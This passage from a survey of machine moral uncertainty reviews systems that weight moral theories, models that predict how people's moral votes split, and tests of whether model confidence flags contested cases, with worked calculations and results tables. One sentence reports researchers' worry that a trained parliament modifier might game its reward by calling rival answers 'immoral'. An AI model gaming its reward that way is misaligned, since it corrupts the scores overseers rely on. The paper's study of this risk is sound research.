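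To make the scores comparable, the program divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. Kyle Bogosian, who proposed this procedure for machines in 2017, wanted the standard deviation to come from a broad, representative set of actions, so that a particular decision could count as unimportant under a theory. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to choose and used only the actions under comparison. With two actions, this removes any difference in how much is at stake under each theory, as in the trolley example. If a theory favors one action, that action always scores two standard deviations higher than the other, so with equal credences the result is a majority vote among the three theories.

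The combined model agreed with 82.3% of the labels on short examples from the commonsense section of ETHICS, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Agreement with commonsense labels |
|---|---|
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

None of the models had trained on that section, although the researchers used 1,000 of its examples to set the utilitarian model's cut-off. The gain from combining the models is real, but it is weak evidence that these credences, or any others, are right, because averaging several imperfect predictors often cancels some of their errors, whatever the predictors represent. The commonsense section leaves out controversial topics, and the researchers did not test the model on dilemmas, so the results provide little evidence about a case like the nurse's.

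Three philosophy PhD students also compared the combined model with Delphi, an earlier model trained on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. The combined model agreed with the students on 14 of 16 pairs of actions, and Delphi agreed with them on 13. All three students thought that neither model would help an expert in ethics, because neither gives reasons.

### Estimating weights from people's choices

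In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) estimated their weights for moral theories from data. To do so, they redefined credence in a theory as the share of the population that holds it.

The data came from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each accepted or rejected 16 proposed transport schemes, giving 1,584 choices. Each scheme raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by five a year. The researchers treated a set of weights on these consequences as a moral theory.

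A latent class model assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the group sizes and weights that make the observed choices most probable. The statistical criterion favored at least four groups, but the researchers used three to keep the results interpretable. The largest group, about 65% of people, cared about all four consequences and most of all about injuries. Another 22% cared mainly about travel time. For the remaining 14%, only tax had a statistically significant effect on choices.

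The researchers then imagined two AI systems making policy for this society. One used a single set of weights, estimated as if everyone were alike. The other, which they call morally uncertain, averaged the three groups' utilities, weighted by group size. Both systems ranked the original 16 schemes in the same order, but they ranked 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies differently (1.7%). In the examples that Martinho and colleagues highlight, the morally uncertain system gave the higher ranking to safer policies that took more time or money.

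The two systems behave similarly because each group's utility is a weighted sum of the same four consequences, and an average of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The "morally uncertain" system therefore makes the same choices as a system with no moral uncertainty that uses the averaged weights. Calculated from the published estimates, these give deaths about 1.8 times the weight of travel time, compared with 1.5 times in the other system. Neither system ever outputs "I don't know", despite the paper's title.

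It is also doubtful whether the groups hold different moral theories, since a commuter who votes for lower vehicle tax may just want to pay less. The problem of units also recurs, because the size of a group's weights in this kind of model partly reflects how consistently its members choose, so averaging the utilities gives more consistent groups extra influence.

### A parliament of language models

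In a moral parliament, an idea developed by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, delegates for each moral theory bargain and then vote. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes using language models as the delegates. Each delegate has a generator that writes answers, a modifier that revises them and an evaluator that scores them.

1. Each generator writes an answer that fits its theory.
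2. The answers circulate, and each modifier revises the answers that began with other delegates.
3. Each evaluator gives every finished answer a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits its theory.
4. The program weights the scores by the credence in each theory, adds them up and picks the answer with the highest total.

In the paper's example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares based on how many calories each person says they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that people should not lie about their needs.

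The researchers plan to train each modifier to balance loyalty to its own theory with compromise with the others. A modifier earns reward for a high score from its own evaluator and for a high total score. It gets a bonus for producing the winning answer, but only if that answer fits its own theory well enough. The researchers worry that a modifier might cheat by writing that the previous answer "would be immoral" and substituting its own. They also note that a parliament's recommendations can be intransitive, so it might recommend A over B, B over C and C over A.

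Bargaining could produce an option that no single theory would have suggested, which the trolley agents can't do. But the last stage amounts to calculating expected choiceworthiness, with scores from 0 to 1 as the common scale. The designer has to supply the credences.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators, using prompts and no training. They showed 40 answers to moral questions to 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. Each answer came with three scores chosen by people, one per theory. The models then scored 20 new answers. For comparison, they also asked each model for one overall score per answer, without the examples. The total squared error was 35% to 72% lower with the three-score method.

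That comparison favors the parliament by construction, because a single score cannot match three different human scores. For the answer that it is wrong to lie even if nobody gets hurt, the human scores were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best possible single score, 0.63, has a total squared error of 0.45. A more useful figure is the typical error of the three-score evaluators, which was 0.22 to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. It measures how well a model can imitate someone's idea of what each theory implies, but it doesn't help determine how much credence a theory deserves.

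### More recent work on weights and theories

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should change with the situation. They start from the share of people who support each theory, then lower a theory's credence in situations where it is hard to apply reliably. Their paper is formal and has no experiments.

In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either a patient in one room or a store of insulin in another. The insulin could save many lives, but only if the blockade continues, and the robot is bad at predicting whether it will. The initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The researchers give the utilitarian verdict on the insulin a reliability of 0.1, which reduces the credence in utilitarianism to 0.06. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two credences become 0.13 and 0.87. For the patient's room, where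 the outcome is clear, they stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

Using different credences for different actions has a strange consequence. Suppose the theories are two forms of utilitarianism, one of which also requires following established rules, such as saving lives where possible.

| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Value, first theory | 1 | 0 |
| Value, second theory | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credences | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
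| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Saving the insulin is better under both theories, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

A simpler diagnosis is that the adjustment mixes doubt about facts with doubt about moral theories. Whether the blockade will last is a question of fact, and a utilitarian who is unsure about it should lower the expected value of the insulin, not their confidence in utilitarianism. If the robot uses the same credences for both actions, it always chooses an action that every theory prefers. Szabo and Modgil could reply that a small robot can't work out those expected values in time. But their method also needs a reliability figure, and in the example they supply it by hand.

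In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) train a language model to follow one chosen moral theory rather than a weighting of several. They took 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen-3-4B, rewarding it both for choosing the action the theory recommends and for reasoning in the theory's terms. On unseen scenarios, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. Models like this could serve as the delegates in a moral parliament.

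The alignment score describes how the model behaves and is not a credence, although the scores for the three theories add up to 1. A softmax converts the rates at which the model's choices match each theory into scores, which depend on the temperature the researchers choose. If the rates were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the top theory would score 0.40 at a temperature of 1 and 0.91 at a temperature of 0.1.

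### Whether any of these systems estimates moral uncertainty

| System | Source of the weights |
|---|---|
| Ecoffet and Lehman | An input, tested over a wide range |
| Takeshita and colleagues | Equal, by appeal to a survey of philosophers |
| Martinho and colleagues | Estimated from 1,584 choices by 99 commuters |
| Ouwerx and colleagues | Left to the designer |
| Szabo and Modgil | Assumed shares of a population, adjusted by hand |
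| An and Du | None (one theory at a time) |

Only Martinho and colleagues estimate their weights from data, and those weights describe how a population divides into groups. Their model assigns 65% of commuters to one group, and would do so whether those commuters were certain of their priorities or had barely thought about them.

Ecoffet and Lehman hope that future agents will revise their own credences from experience, but their current design does not seem able to support this. The utilitarian reward function measures how many people were harmed, and the deontological one measures how much of the harm the agent caused. Neither function's output depends on which theory is true, so an agent could train for ten million steps in the trolley worlds without finding any evidence for one theory over the other.

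These systems could still produce an uncertainty score for each case by adding up the credence behind each verdict and taking the entropy of the resulting distribution. For the nurse's silence, the entropy would be high if theories with a total credence of 0.6 condemned it and the rest permitted it, and zero if every theory condemned it. The score would distinguish cases where the theories disagree from cases where they agree, but it would be only as reliable as the credences.

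The action a system chooses does not show how uncertain it is between moral theories. In the simplified trolley example, with ten people on the track and a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism, variance voting makes the agent switch, even though most of its credence is in a theory that forbids switching. An agent certain of utilitarianism would also switch.

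## Learning how people's moral judgments are spread

Researchers can also set moral theories aside and train a model to predict how a group of people would divide over a case. Such a prediction is easier to check than a credence in a moral theory, because anyone can collect more judgments on the case. But the model predicts moral disagreement, which does not by itself show how uncertain anyone should be.

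### Keeping the votes

Suppose ten people judge the nurse's silence and six call it wrong. A dataset of majority labels records "wrong", just as it would if all ten had agreed. A soft label is a training target that keeps the split, here 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "acceptable". If the model gives "wrong" a probability of p, the cross-entropy loss for this case becomes

loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

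| Probability of "wrong" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.6, and it rises if the model is more confident than that. The minimum is 0.67 rather than zero because even someone who knew the exact split couldn't be sure how the next voter would vote.

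A soft label still discards the number of votes, since 6 of 10 and 600 of 1,000 both become 0.6. Suppose the voters are a random sample, and that before the vote every possible share of the wider population was equally likely to think the silence wrong (a uniform prior). After k of n people vote "wrong", the estimated share is m = (k + 1)/(n + 2), and its standard deviation is

√(m(1 − m)/(n + 3))

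The posterior standard deviation of the share who call the silence wrong is about 0.14 when 6 of 10 people say so and 0.015 when 600 of 1,000 do. The chance that most of the population would call the silence acceptable is 27% after ten votes and negligible after 1,000. The extra votes make the estimate of the share more precise, but people are as divided as before.

### Scruples and the best reachable score

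*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collects 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters vote that the writer, the other person, everyone or no one was in the wrong, or that more information is needed. The last option, which received 2.1% of votes in the development set, lets commenters report missing detail instead of guessing. The stories have 626,714 votes in total, but the median story has only eight, so most splits are about as imprecise as a result of 6 votes out of 10.

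A softmax output of 0.5 could be a prediction that people will split evenly, or it could reflect uncertainty about which verdict everyone will agree on. Lourie and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing the model's last layer. Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. The new layer raises e to the power of each logit and uses the results, called alphas, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible splits. The ratio of the alphas gives the predicted split, and their sum measures the model's confidence in it.

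| Alphas for "wrong" and "acceptable" | Predicted share | Standard deviation | What the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.47 | Near-unanimity, on an unknown verdict |
| 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | A division of uncertain size |
| 600 and 400 | 0.6 | 0.015 | Very nearly 60/40 |

Training minimizes the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed vote counts. Suppose two models both predict an even split, the first with low confidence (alphas of 1 and 1) and the second with high confidence (alphas of 100 and 100). If ten votes split five to five, the first model gave that result a probability of 9% and the second 24%. If all ten people vote "wrong", the probabilities are 9% and 0.1%. Large alphas therefore reduce the loss only where the model can predict that the votes will divide.

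Since even a perfect model's loss isn't zero, Lourie and colleagues estimated the lowest reachable loss. They fitted one Dirichlet distribution to the vote counts of all the stories, combined it with each story's own votes to get a range of plausible true splits, and averaged the loss over that range. In simulations, the estimate for cross-entropy was off by about 1% or less. They also built a simpler dataset, Dilemmas, in which crowdworkers picked the less ethical action from each of 10,000 pairs of short descriptions, such as "putting parsley on my roommates scrambled eggs".

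| Cross-entropy on development data (lower is better) | Stories | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 1.043 | 0.578 |
| RoBERTa, soft labels | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| RoBERTa, Dirichlet layer | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Estimated best | 0.735 | 0.495 |

Training on the votes instead of majority labels closed only about 5% of the gap between RoBERTa's score and the best score on the stories, and about 10% on Dilemmas. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because the researchers first corrected every model's temperature, which reduces some of the overconfidence that majority labels cause. The Dirichlet layer also outputs a number for its confidence in the predicted split, but cross-entropy scores only the split itself, so these results can't show whether that number is reliable.

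Lourie and colleagues suspect that the models struggled more with complicated stories than with basic ethical judgments. The vote frequencies support this suspicion, because a model that ignored the stories and always predicted the overall frequencies should score roughly 1.1, not much worse than RoBERTa. However, the paper lists 1.609 for its own baseline of this kind.

Larger models did not always do better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data. Training lowered their cross-entropy on Dilemmas from 0.71–0.74 to 0.68–0.70. Two of the three still did slightly worse than answering 50–50 every time, and all three did worse than RoBERTa had in 2020.

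One example pairs posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry at a boyfriend for his lack of trust. Eighty percent of the annotators thought the anger was less ethical. Mistral assigned that answer a probability of 5%. GPT-4 assigned it 99.8%, which matches the majority but leaves only 0.2% for the view of the other annotators. GPT-4's cross-entropy on this pair is about 1.25, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.50 for a correct 80/20 prediction (lower is better).

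### Calibration against divided votes

If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 on 100 cases, and 60% of people judge each case wrong, its answer matches the majority label every time. Its accuracy is then 100% and its average confidence 60%, so by the usual measure it is 40 points underconfident, although each prediction exactly matches how people are divided. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite example, in which a model that puts 100% on the majority's answer to a 60–40 case has no calibration error, even though its prediction doesn't reflect the disagreement at all.

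*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on a dataset in which 100 people judged how the two sentences in each pair were logically related. A predictor that matched the vote shares exactly had an expected calibration error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its calibration error to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the human vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The dataset doesn't contain moral judgments, but the same arithmetic applies wherever people disagree.

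Scoring against individual votes solves part of the problem, since a randomly chosen voter agrees with the 0.6 model 60% of the time. But averages can still hide errors. If a model gives 0.75 to both a 60–40 case and a 90–10 case, random voters will agree with it 75% of the time overall, even though it is off by 15 points on each case.

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model's predictions with people's answers case by case. They measure the distance between the predicted and observed shares for each answer, the difference in entropy, and whether the model ranks the answers in the same order as the voters. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes another calibration metric for probabilistic labels.

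Scoring a model case by case requires many votes on each case. If the true split is 60–40 and only ten people vote, the observed share will be off by 0.12 on average, so even a model that predicted the true split exactly would seem to make errors of that size.

### Individual values and group norms

People's votes on a moral question can split evenly because everyone is torn or because two equally large groups confidently disagree. Researchers can't tell which from votes on a single case, but they can from repeated choices by the same people. The Moral Machine website provides such data by asking visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. A typical session has 13 scenarios, and the site had collected over 30 million responses by October 2017.

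Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to these choices. Each person has a weight for features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of its features, and the probability that the person chooses to swerve is

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵁ)

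where U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course. The model assumes that people's weights follow a normal distribution around a group norm, and it estimates the norm, the variation around it and each person's weights together.

If U is 0 for everybody, each person has a probability of 0.5 and the group splits evenly. If U is 3 for half the group and −3 for the rest, the group still splits evenly, but each person's probability is either 0.95 or 0.05. The same arithmetic separates uncertainty within models from uncertainty between them, with people here in place of models.

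The group norm also helps when there is little data on a person. Kim and colleagues trained the model on eight choices per person and predicted the other five. Its accuracy improved as the group grew from 4 to 128 people, while a version that treated everyone separately did not improve. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people answered more slowly when the model's predicted probability of their choice was near 0.5. This suggests that the probability partly reflects individual hesitation, though scenes with more characters could also take longer to read.

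Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions to compare a neural network with a simpler model that adds up weights. The network was 77.4% accurate and the simpler model 76.3%. In one dilemma, a choice between a man and a boy with the car on the man's side, 11% of people saved the man. The network predicted 10% and the simpler model 42%. The researchers chose dilemmas like this one because the network did better on them, so they aren't typical, but they show that models with similar overall accuracy can predict very different splits in people's judgments.

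These models have a large advantage over a model reading about the nurse, which has to infer from a paragraph of text what the patient has been told and which facts the writer left out. The neural network received every dilemma as 42 numbers that described it completely.

### When disagreement counts as error

Soft labels keep every vote as an opinion, while another family of models treats votes as imperfect readings of one true label. The classic version, by Dawid and Skene, estimates how often each annotator confuses one label with another and uses those rates to infer the true label.

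The calculation works as it did for the 100 independent judges. If both labels start out equally likely and every annotator is right 80% of the time, a 6–4 split gives odds of 16 to 1 in favor of "wrong", or a probability of 94%. A 600–400 split makes "wrong" practically certain. The soft label for "wrong" would be 0.6 in both cases. The annotator model's probability measures confidence in the supposed true label, so it can approach 1 while 40% of people still disagree.

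*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) applied a model of this kind to more than 250,000 annotations of whether texts express moral foundations, such as care, fairness or loyalty. It added Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick as extra annotators, and these language models typically ranked in the top quarter. On average, the language models missed 19% of the moral content that the model inferred was there, compared with 53% for people, but they had a higher false alarm rate, at 16% compared with 10% for people.

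Skorski and Landowska's method assumes one true label per text, so it attributes disagreement to annotators' errors, although they describe it as capturing inherent human disagreement. That may be reasonable for judging whether a post appeals to loyalty, where an annotator can overlook something. It is much harder to defend for the nurse's silence, because the method would treat someone who consistently gives more weight to the family's wishes than most annotators do as unreliable.

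Soft labels have the opposite weakness, since they count careless answers as moral views. Lourie and colleagues vetted the crowdworkers for Dilemmas with a tool that scores each worker's reliability by agreement with other workers. This presumably removed some careless workers, but it may also have removed some thoughtful dissenters.

### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Ni and colleagues compared the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built on the same base models to test whether this approach helps a model predict how annotators split. Their five datasets cover hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies, but none contains moral verdicts.

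On the most divided examples, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than ordinary chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen examples, the results were mixed. Asking the chat models to reason step by step brought them closer to the human split in 70% of comparisons on the divided examples, so writing out reasoning doesn't seem to explain why the reasoning models did worse. Ni and colleagues suspect the cause is training on single correct answers. In a sample of outputs they read, the reasoning models usually treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account.

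In 98% of comparisons on examples that divided annotators, asking a large language model for the share of annotators who would choose a label worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Small models trained on thousands of human votes often beat the large ones. On divided chatbot preferences, one such small model, ModernBERT, had an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the best large language model.

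Entrants in the LeWiDi-2025 competition were asked to predict either the whole distribution of annotators' answers or each annotator's answer (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, predict each distribution ten times. Averaging the ten predictions reduced the error on all four datasets, for example from 1.00 to 0.91 on ratings of sarcasm. Having another model grade the reasoning and keeping the prediction with the best grade gave an error of 1.01 on the same ratings. Choosing the best prediction in hindsight would have given 0.51, so the ten included good predictions that the grades didn't identify. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) got competitive results by predicting each annotator's answer and adding up the predictions.

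The closest evidence on moral verdicts comes from Russo and colleagues, who used 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as Scruples. They sampled as many verdicts from each model as people had given, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the behavior acceptable. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini did about as well as the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, with an average gap of 0.25. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap for the GPT models was about 0.34, often because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

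An average gap of 0.25 is poor, because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly from full consensus to an even split, and a program that always answered 0.5 would do about as well. That program would make its errors on the clear cases, while the models made theirs on the contested ones. Russo and colleagues reduced the gap slightly, to 0.22, by pooling verdicts from several models. Their figures may understate what the models could do, since they relied on sampling, which Ni and colleagues found to be the weaker method.

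Training on human decisions helps somewhat. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, fine-tuning on a small number of human choices made models express indecision more often, but the models still didn't fully match people on when to be undecided. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

### Delphi and whose judgments count

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments. Delphi predicted how people would judge an action, but its answers reached the public as verdicts, given in short phrases. It answered that killing a bear was "wrong", killing one to save a child was "ok", and killing one to please a child was "wrong". It matched the annotators' judgment on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, and its public demo received over four million queries.

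Talat and colleagues objected that averaging crowd judgments makes a norm out of a description. One way to spell out the objection is this.

1. The training data record what certain annotators thought.
2. Training condenses their judgments into one answer per case.
3. The system presents that answer as "It's wrong", without mentioning the annotators.
4. Users can therefore take a fact about annotators for a claim about what they ought to do.

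In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as a descriptive model that predicts people's judgments. They cite John Rawls, whose 1951 procedure for ethics, as they read it, starts from the moral opinions of many people. Rawls later added constraints from theory, so that ethics works "from both ends", and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step from the bottom up. They acknowledge its biases and inconsistencies, but argue that AI systems already make morally loaded decisions and that an imperfect grasp of human norms is better than none.

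This defense fits the research goal better than it fits the product, because an answer like "It's wrong" reads as a moral judgment rather than a survey result. The paper also calls the training data a "moral textbook" and counts agreement with annotators as the correct judgment. Rawls's approach sometimes requires people to reject widely held beliefs because they conflict with justice, and an average of those beliefs gives no reason to reject them.

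Reporting the split would answer part of the objection. "Six in ten annotators called this wrong" is a description, and from it the user learns that four in ten disagreed. The user still wouldn't know who the annotators were. The votes in Scruples come from people who chose to comment on a Reddit forum between November 2018 and April 2019, after reading only the poster's side, and those in the Moral Machine come from visitors to a website. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

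Pooling judgments from different communities can also produce a split that describes none of them. If 90% of one community and 30% of another think the nurse's silence was wrong, and the two are equally represented, the soft label is 0.6. That label would mislead a hospital that serves only one of the two communities. A hierarchical model like Kim and colleagues' could estimate each community's norm separately if the data include each person's community.

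Prompting has not been a good substitute for that information. Russo and colleagues told models to answer as forum members of a given age and gender. In another version, they supplied political leanings inferred from commenters' activity. Models given either prompt did slightly worse than the plain GPT models.

The most relevant group for the nurse may be patients with a terminal illness, and the most relevant person is the nurse's own patient. If 600 of 1,000 forum users call the nurse's silence wrong, we can estimate the share of the whole forum that agrees to within a few percentage points, but we learn little about how many terminally ill patients would want to be told.

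## Using a model's confidence to find contested cases

Training a model to predict vote splits requires a dataset that keeps the votes. A simpler idea is to train a model only on verdicts and treat low confidence as a sign that people would disagree. If this worked, any moral classifier could flag contested cases without extra data.

### The ETHICS test

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset and used it to test this idea. The researchers deliberately left moral dilemmas out of the main dataset. They kept a short commonsense scenario only if at least four of the five crowdworkers who relabelled it agreed, and they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. For longer scenarios, they used posts from the same Reddit forum as Scruples, keeping those with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement about whether the writer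 was in the wrong.

The researchers then built a separate test from about 1,000 contentious posts, on which each side got between 40% and 60% of the votes. They trained three language models on the clear cases and checked whether the models were less certain about contentious posts than about clear ones.

| Model | Accuracy, normal test | Accuracy, hard test | AUROC for finding contentious posts |
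|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 58% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 69% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 56% |

The accuracy figures are for commonsense scenarios, and the hard test contains the examples that were most difficult for two smaller models. Guessing gives 50% in every column.

Even RoBERTa-large's 69% would be of limited use. Suppose 100 posts in 1,000 are contentious, and the uncertainty scores of contentious and clear posts follow bell curves with the same spread. A threshold that catches 50 of the contentious posts would also flag about 220 clear ones, so fewer than one in five flagged posts would be contentious. The test was also easier than real use, because it left out posts with agreement between 60% and 95%.

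This may be partly because the models learned only from cases on which people largely agreed. Training rewarded greater confidence on every one of these examples. If the word "lied" usually came with the label "wrong", a model could be confident that the nurse was wrong to lie to the patient, whatever the family's reasons.

Models can also be uncertain about clear cases because they misread them. People agreed on the answers in the hard test, but the best model got only 63% right. Entropy is high whether a model has detected real considerations on both sides or has misread the story, so high-entropy cases include confusing ones as well as contested ones. The models could also read at most 512 tokens, so they may have missed the end of long posts. RoBERTa-large was both the most accurate model and the best at finding contentious posts, which fits this explanation, but three models are too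 few to establish a pattern.

Trivial details also affected the probabilities. A smaller model, BERT-base, gave a 55% probability that it was wrong to advise "Lauren" to be sterilized "to improve the gene pool", and 46% when the researchers changed the name to "Ruth". Both answers have an entropy above 0.99 bits, so a rule based on entropy would flag the case as contested, although few people would defend the advice.

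Newer models interpret such scenarios much better. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, found that GPT-4 was 95% accurate on a small sample of short commonsense scenarios. But they didn't use the contentious posts, and they told GPT-4 to give a definitive answer even when the question wasn't straightforward. No one seems to have published a rerun of the contentious test with recent models. A model that interprets scenarios better should be more confident about clear cases, which would raise the AUROC unless the model also became just as confident about contested ones.

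### Firm answers to ambiguous questions

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 language models on MoralChoice, a survey of scenarios that each offer two actions. The survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. The researchers based the scenarios on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, which include "do not kill" and "do not deceive".

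They measured each model's choices and uncertainty as follows.

1. They put each scenario into six question forms, using three templates and both orders of the two actions.
2. They asked each form ten times (five for low-ambiguity scenarios) and matched each reply to an action.
3. The share of replies that chose an action is its action likelihood for that form. The average over the six forms is its marginal action likelihood.
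4. The entropy of the averaged likelihoods measures the model's overall uncertainty.

The overall entropy then splits in the same way as an ensemble's, with question forms in place of models:

entropy of the average = average entropy within each form + inconsistency between forms

Suppose the survey asks whether the nurse should tell the patient or stay silent. A model that chooses each action half the time in every form of the question has a marginal likelihood of 0.5 for each action and an entropy of 1 bit, all of it within the forms. A model that always chooses whichever action comes first has the same marginal likelihood and entropy, but all of its entropy is inconsistency across forms, because its choice depends only on the order of the options.

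Refusals can also look like uncertainty. If a model gave no valid answer to a question form, Scherrer and colleagues set its likelihood to 0.5 for that form. They reduced the problem by instructing models not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions.

In low-ambiguity scenarios, most models chose the action that annotators preferred. The exceptions were mostly very small models. Among these, three small OpenAI models were fairly certain within each question form but gave different answers to different forms, while small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain whichever form the researchers used.

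Most models were uncertain in high-ambiguity scenarios, as the researchers expected. But GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, text-davinci-003, Claude v1.3, Claude Instant v1.1, PaLM 2 and Flan-T5-XL had firm preferences. Their average entropy was about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to choosing one action 80% of the time. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models also tended to choose the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and each of these four models chose to refuse at least 75% of the time. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on human preferences caused this agreement. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the questions have obvious answers.

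A model may be right to have a firm preference in these scenarios. The researchers wrote 100 high-ambiguity scenarios by hand, used text-davinci-003 to generate more, and removed duplicates and incoherent examples. They designed each scenario as a value conflict in which both actions seem bad, but they did not select scenarios by whether people disagreed about them. Lying to a murderer is also a value conflict, and a model should be confident about it. GPT-4 generated the low-ambiguity scenarios, so models could respond differently to the two sets partly because of their style.

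Firm preferences have since become more common. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios. For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 0.5. Newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to favor following the rule more strongly than older ones, often with a probability above 0.75. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for the main results, but switching it on made little difference.

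They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios and sorted the results into three categories: most people would break the rule, most would follow it, or the split was between 40% and 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's category on half the scenarios, and GPT-4o mini on 65%. These figures are rough because each person saw only one of up to four versions of each scenario, so there were probably about 33 answers per version. A sample of that size from an evenly divided population would fall outside the 40–60% range roughly 30% of the time.

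### Adding noise to a model's attention

Kwon and colleagues tested whether making a model less certain would bring its choices closer to people's. They gave 32 open models trolley-style dilemmas and calculated entropy from the probabilities each model assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They used 1,000 dilemmas for each of nine dimensions, such as more or fewer people, young or old people, humans or pets, and swerving or staying on course.

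Visitors to the Moral Machine website strongly preferred to save more people but were much less decided between swerving and staying on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both dimensions, so their confidence was a poor guide to which kinds of dilemma leave people undecided. Gemma models tended to be confident on every dimension, while Llama models tended to be unsure throughout.

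Kwon and colleagues then added noise to the models by applying dropout to their attention weights, which determine how heavily each token draws on the others. Dropout sets a random share of these weights to zero. Developers normally use it only during training, but the researchers left it on while the models answered, at rates of 5% and 10%.

To compare the models with people, they used another 10,000 dilemmas that mixed the nine dimensions. For each dimension, they estimated an average effect, such as how much being young instead of old changes a character's chance of being spared. The distance between a model and people is

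D = √(sum over the nine dimensions of (human effect − model effect)²)

A distance of 0 would mean that the model's average preferences matched people's exactly.

| Model | No dropout | 5% dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.303 | 1.272 | 1.339 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |

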